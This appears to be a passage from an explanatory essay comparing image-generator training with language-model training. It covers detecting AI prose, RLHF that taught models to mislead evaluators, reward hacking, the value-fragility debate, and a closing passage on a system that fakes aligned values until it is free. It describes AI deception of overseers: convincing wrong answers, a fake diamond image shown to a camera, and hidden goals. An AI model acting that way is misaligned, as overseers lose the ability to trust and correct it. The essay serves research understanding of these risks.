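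The readers explained every decision, mentioning vocabulary in 53% of explanations, including words such as "testament" and "crucial", and sentence structure in 36%, including lists of exactly three things. About a fifth of the explanations mentioned quotations that sounded too much like the rest of the article. Different readers relied on different clues. Only one noticed the recurring names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another took informality as a sign of a human writer and caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, which used contractions and slang.

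Russell and colleagues then tried to write the skill down. They paid the five readers to list their clues and compiled the lists into a guidebook with explanations and examples. They gave the guidebook to o1-pro as a list of habits to avoid when writing new articles, and to GPT-4o as a guide to detecting AI text. The table shows the share of AI articles that each detector caught, out of 30 in each column.

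| Detector | Ordinary o1-pro articles | o1-pro articles written to avoid the clues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote of the five readers | 97% | 100% |
| Pangram, a commercial classifier | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4o without the guidebook | 57% | 7% |
| GPT-4o with the guidebook | 80% | 3% |

The guidebook helped GPT-4o with ordinary articles but was useless against articles written to evade it. Those articles were just as hard for the readers, since o1-pro tried to avoid every clue they had been able to list. As a group, the readers still caught every article, partly because o1-pro left some of those clues in and partly because they noticed new ones, such as too many people with titles like "Dr." and "Prof." Pangram, which learned from examples instead of a guidebook, came close to matching the readers. Similarly, with pictures, people and trained classifiers could recognize flaws that a written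 rule missed.

Models from 2024 wrote these articles, and newer models may write differently. Recognizing machine-written text is also a different task from recognizing bad writing.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text. The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as irrelevance, repetition and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, decided whether each text was slop, and then highlighted the bad passages.

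The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other, but a measure that corrects for this was still only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed better on where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's highlights. This figure is not corrected for chance, and editors who highlight a lot of text will overlap by luck. Still, it suggests that asking editors to mark bad passages yields more consistent labels than asking whether the whole text is slop.

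Edits are another way to collect such labels, because an editor can improve a sentence without defining good prose. When an editor rewrites a clumsy sentence, the old and new versions form a pair that differs in one place, like a good picture and its damaged copy. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) builds a reward for writing quality from such edits and combines it with extra computation while the model writes. But the edits reflect the editor's taste, so a model trained on them may exchange one recognizable style for another.

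General preference data may make machine-sounding prose more common. The choices that Findeis's group examined favored long answers and numbered lists, and people complain about both in AI text. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an early version of *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), found that five to ten simple concepts, such as the use of several paragraphs and headers, account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Shaib and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that reward models overvalue length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model trained on such rewards would learn these habits for much the same reason that image generators learn glossy skin.

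### Comparing text with pictures

Four conditions made it easier to train image generators to avoid malformed hands. People recognize the flaw quickly, agree about it, and can point to it, and researchers can make pairs of pictures that differ only in the flaw. Prose meets these conditions less well.

| Condition | Obviously malformed hand | Machine-sounding prose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Seconds or less | Minutes per article |
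| Agreement | Nearly complete | Strong among experienced readers on whether AI wrote it; close to chance on whether it is slop |
| Location | One small region | Often a passage, sometimes the whole text |
| Matched pairs | Damage one hand in a good picture | Rewrite one passage of a bad text |

When judgements are slow, an hour of work yields few of them. Shaib's editors took 10 to 15 minutes for each news article, and the pay in Russell's study implies that its readers took 4 to 8. Both figures include time spent highlighting, and Russell's readers also wrote explanations, so a first impression would take less time. Christiano's contractors needed only three to five seconds to compare two video clips. An hour of work yields 720 comparisons at five seconds each, but only 12 at five minutes each.

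Some habits are noticeable only across many texts. If a model often gives the name Emily to people it quotes, a reader will notice only after seeing dozens of its articles. Each article is fine on its own, so a person comparing two of them has no reason to reject either. A developer could find the habit by comparing large collections of AI and human text, as FID does with pictures, provided that the comparison is sensitive to names.

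Matched pairs are the most promising condition, but researchers have to construct them carefully. Russell's human and AI articles share a title and are roughly the same length, yet differ in almost every sentence. That makes them good for testing readers, but as training pairs they would have the same problem as two pictures made from different noise, because a model could learn the publication's house style or typing errors along with its better prose. Edited passages avoid much of this problem.

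The pattern seen in pictures probably also holds for clichés, padding and other faults in writing that an editor can mark and repair. It is less likely to hold for the overall judgement that a text is slop, because people don't share a consistent standard that a reward model could learn.

### Errors that the judge doesn't notice

Unlike a malformed hand or a tired phrase, which readers can see on the page, a false statement can look exactly like a true one. A reader who doesn't know the answer may choose whichever statement sounds better. Findeis and colleagues cite evidence from Hosking and colleagues (2024) that annotators sometimes prefer an assertive answer to a truthful one.

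*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines the effect of using such judgements as the training reward. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method Christiano's group used for the backflip. The researchers trained language models to answer questions and write programs, and had people evaluate the results. Training on human approval made the models' wrong answers more convincing to the evaluators.

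The researchers then replaced the imperfect reward with an exact one, given for an answer only if it was correct and for a program only if it passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this reward did nothing to improve the explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. A developer who tracked only approval would have seen little benefit from training that made the models more accurate.

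A simple calculation shows why visible flaws are different. Suppose that people approve every correct answer and also a share $m$ of the wrong ones. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct, the approval rate is

$$A = a + (1 - a)\,m$$

For an obvious flaw such as a sixth finger, the share of errors people miss, $m$, is close to 0, so a model can raise approval only by making fewer mistakes. Suppose instead that half the answers are correct and people miss 30% of the errors. Approval is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%. The model could raise it to 80% by getting 71% of its answers right, or by making its wrong answers persuasive enough that people miss 60% of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, and persuasion may be easier to learn than the subject.

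Persuasion also weakens the incentive to answer correctly. If people miss a fraction $m$ of errors, correcting one wrong answer raises the expected number of approvals by $1 - m$. That gain is 0.7 when people miss 30% of errors and 0.4 when they miss 60%.

This is worse than the problem with shadows, where people's choices were merely uninformative. People who find a wrong answer convincing choose it more often than chance, so collecting more of their votes reinforces the mistake in a reward model.

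The methods that worked for hands don't fix this by themselves. Evaluators can't highlight an error they haven't noticed, and an editor who believes a false claim will improve the wording and keep the claim. A rubric derived from evaluators' choices might show that they favor confident answers, which would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't identify which confident answers were false. Written checks such as Ban and colleagues' veto have the same limit.

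The exact reward improved correctness because it used known answers and program tests instead of evaluators' opinions. Real photographs similarly provide a reference for shadows. Many questions people ask chatbots have no reference answer.

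## Does learning to draw faces show that machines can learn human values?

Nobody has written down everything that people value, just as nobody has written a rule that separates normal hands from malformed ones. If a generator can learn what a face looks like from examples, perhaps an AI system can learn what people value the same way. Writers on AI risk disagree about the comparison, largely because a system can use what it has learned in very different ways.

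Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the pessimistic case in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, without caring whether the discovery or the friend was real.

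Yudkowsky wrote, "A single blow and all value shatters," though he added that only some blows would do this. He did not object to a future full of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, but he thought that even such a future depends on values like our taste for novelty, which evolution happened to give us. He argued that most possible maximizers would explore for a while and then repeat the best thing they had found.

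### The missing nose

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that Yudkowsky's examples only show what happens when a whole component of value drops to zero. Faces are fragile in that sense too, since a face without a nose looks wrong at once. But machines that learn faces from examples don't leave out the nose. Grace's post includes eight portraits from the website thispersondoesnotexist.com, not picked for quality, and reports that almost none of the site's faces are blatantly misshapen. (Grace did once see one made of "neon green goo".)

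Grace thinks that leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake someone would make when writing down human values from memory, just as "a child drawing a face from memory" might leave out the nose. A system trained on a lot of data should make smaller errors. People's values also differ, so a system could get one person's values slightly wrong and still fall within the normal human range. Grace couldn't describe any disastrous values that are close enough to human ones to come out of such training.

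In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel makes a broader version of the argument. Machines have learned to recognize faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can specify either skill precisely, so he asks why learning human preferences should be different.

Image generators are strong evidence that training can capture every major part of something nobody can define. But StyleGAN, which generated the website's portraits, was less reliable on earrings and hands than on faces, because its training photographs gave it less to learn from there. A system that learned values from examples might have the same weakness. It would probably learn about boredom, which comes up all the time, but it might do badly on questions about technologies that don't exist yet.

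### Drawing a face and searching for the best one

Critics of Grace's post replied that drawing faces is the wrong comparison. A face generator turns random noise into pictures that resemble its training photographs. A system that plans would predict the results of many possible actions, score each result and choose the action with the highest score. The equivalent for faces would be to search all possible pictures for the one that a face-scoring network scores highest, and that picture typically isn't a face.

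StyleGAN's discriminator is an example of such a scorer. Its training hardly constrains its scores for patterns that no camera would record and the generator never draws. Some of those patterns will score very high by accident, and a search over pixels can find them. A search of this kind produced Chen's optimized noise, which got a better FID than real photographs.

Small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, as the critics accept. Let $U(s)$ be the real value of an outcome $s$ and $\hat{U}(s)$ the score that the system has learned, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\hat{s}$ is the outcome with the highest learned score and $s^*$ is the one that is really best, then

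$$U(\hat{s}) \ge \hat{U}(\hat{s}) - \varepsilon \ge \hat{U}(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

If the learned score is never off by more than 0.1, the option it ranks highest is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. The critics expect the score to be nearly perfect in ordinary cases but badly wrong in a few. Low average error on the training examples doesn't rule this out.

Suppose a system chooses among plans whose real values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Its scorer is exactly right, except that one plan in a million is a disaster worth −100 and the scorer gives it 100. The average error over all plans is only 0.0002. The system scores some number of random plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

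| Plans searched | Chance of choosing a disaster | Average real value of the chosen plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | −0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −59.5 |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% | −100.0 |

With one plan, the system is sampling, like a face generator. With ten million, it almost always chooses a disaster, although the scorer hasn't changed. Someone who checked the scorer on a thousand random plans would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. (The result depends on the errors being rare and huge. If they followed a bell curve, as in the earlier example of choosing among 100 pictures, searching would still improve the outcome.)

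The example also supports an answer to the critics. Searching a thousand plans gets nearly all the available benefit at a risk of 0.1%, so there is no need to search ten million. Image generators work well partly because they don't look for the highest-scoring picture. StyleGAN draws an ordinary face when it starts from its most probable noise input. Developers could likewise build systems that consider a modest number of plans a sensible person might make.

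That answer gets weaker when people want something better than the examples. A language model's most probable essay is a single word or the same word repeated, so anyone who wants an excellent essay needs some measure of quality to search with. Searching for a cure that no doctor has found also requires such a measure. A thousand plans were enough in the example only because good plans were common. If only one plan in ten million were good, a search long enough to find it would also turn up about ten disastrous plans.

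Risk also builds up with use. A system that searches a thousand plans for every decision has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a thousand decisions. When a face generator fails, it does little harm and developers can retrain it, so Grace reasonably expects they could get the rate of goo faces "pretty low". They can't learn from an irreversible mistake in that way. Still, a system that usually decides well but occasionally fails badly is less frightening than one whose every plan leads toward a worthless future.

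The reward hacking in image generators supports the critics on this point more than it supports Grace, although the damage to the pictures was usually easy to see.

### When people can't judge the examples

Faces are also easy to learn because nobody has to decide which examples are good. Every photograph in StyleGAN's training set showed a real face. There is no similar collection of good decisions, since records of what people do contain plenty of cruelty and error. Developers would have to rely on people to sort them, and people are much worse at judging a plan's consequences than at noticing a missing nose.

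In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. If the system lets a thief take the diamond but puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the viewers will approve. A scorer trained on their approval will learn to rate the trick as highly as real protection. More examples won't help, because the viewers will approve of the trick every time.

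This is not the kind of difference in values that Grace had in mind. People disagree about how much justice matters compared with happiness, but practically everyone would object to the fake diamond if they knew about it. The success with faces and hands is therefore most relevant to values that people can recognize from what they are shown. When the important facts are hidden, a closer comparison is wrong shadows, which people often miss, or the wrong answers that language models learned to make convincing.

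### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett moved the debate from faces to language models. He distinguishes between an AI system that understands human values, a function people can use to judge how good any outcome is, and a system that cares about the values in that function. He argues that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, came close to providing the function, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's.

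Barnett thinks MIRI's researchers should therefore accept that this part of the problem is easier than they used to suggest. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares gave the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron but leaves out everything else he wants. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems to make mistakes like that. He also quotes a MIRI research agenda that makes a similar comparison with images: nobody can write a rule that identifies cats, but a system can learn to identify them from examples, and perhaps it could learn values that way too.

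Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He thinks the hard part is getting the system to prefer what humans approve of, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because developers have to get a detailed pattern into the system's preferences by a method that is already unreliable. But this doesn't fully answer Barnett, who had agreed that GPT-4's knowledge of human values didn't prove it cared about them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to have such good language skills so early.

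The two sides then argued about how much a queryable function helps. One side said that if developers can have a system ask GPT what is good, the instruction is very short, however complicated human values are. A skeptic replied that telling the system to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever picks up is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model built into the system could follow the system's whole train of thought.

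That would help with missing context, but the system might still search for plans that the language model wrongly rates highly. Barnett's evidence comes from questions that people ordinarily ask, and a planner could have the model rate much stranger outcomes. One commenter suggested making systems reason in text that people can read, which might expose some bad plans before anyone carries them out.

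Image generators show in a small way that knowledge alone doesn't determine how a system behaves. The HAD team taught SDXL names for flaws, and those names could steer it away from malformed bodies or toward them, depending on the kind of prompt they appeared in. A face generator has no goals of its own, so its success is little evidence that a system with goals would adopt the values it can describe.

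It isn't clear how to tell whether a language model prefers something or merely predicts it. Several commenters challenged the confident claim that GPT-4 only predicts, since nobody understood its inner workings well enough to know. One of them, VojtaKovarik, thought that existing models do care about people's preferences in some sense, but that powerful systems would need to care robustly. That means having no conflicting aims and behaving well in unfamiliar situations, even under much stronger optimization. VojtaKovarik would be more optimistic, for example, about a model that users can't trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

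A year later, Barnett restated his main point more simply in a review of his post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that many people around 2015 worried that an AI system would follow a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, but that language models usually do what users mean. Another reviewer, Seth Herd, called the post extremely important but said that the discussion "essentially failed to make progress".

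Grace also notes an exception to the argument. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want until it is free to act on its own. Its real values could then be almost anything, and developers could learn nothing about them from its good behavior in training. Realistic faces can't show how likely this is, because a generator can draw a convincing face without having a hidden aim or understanding that people are testing it.
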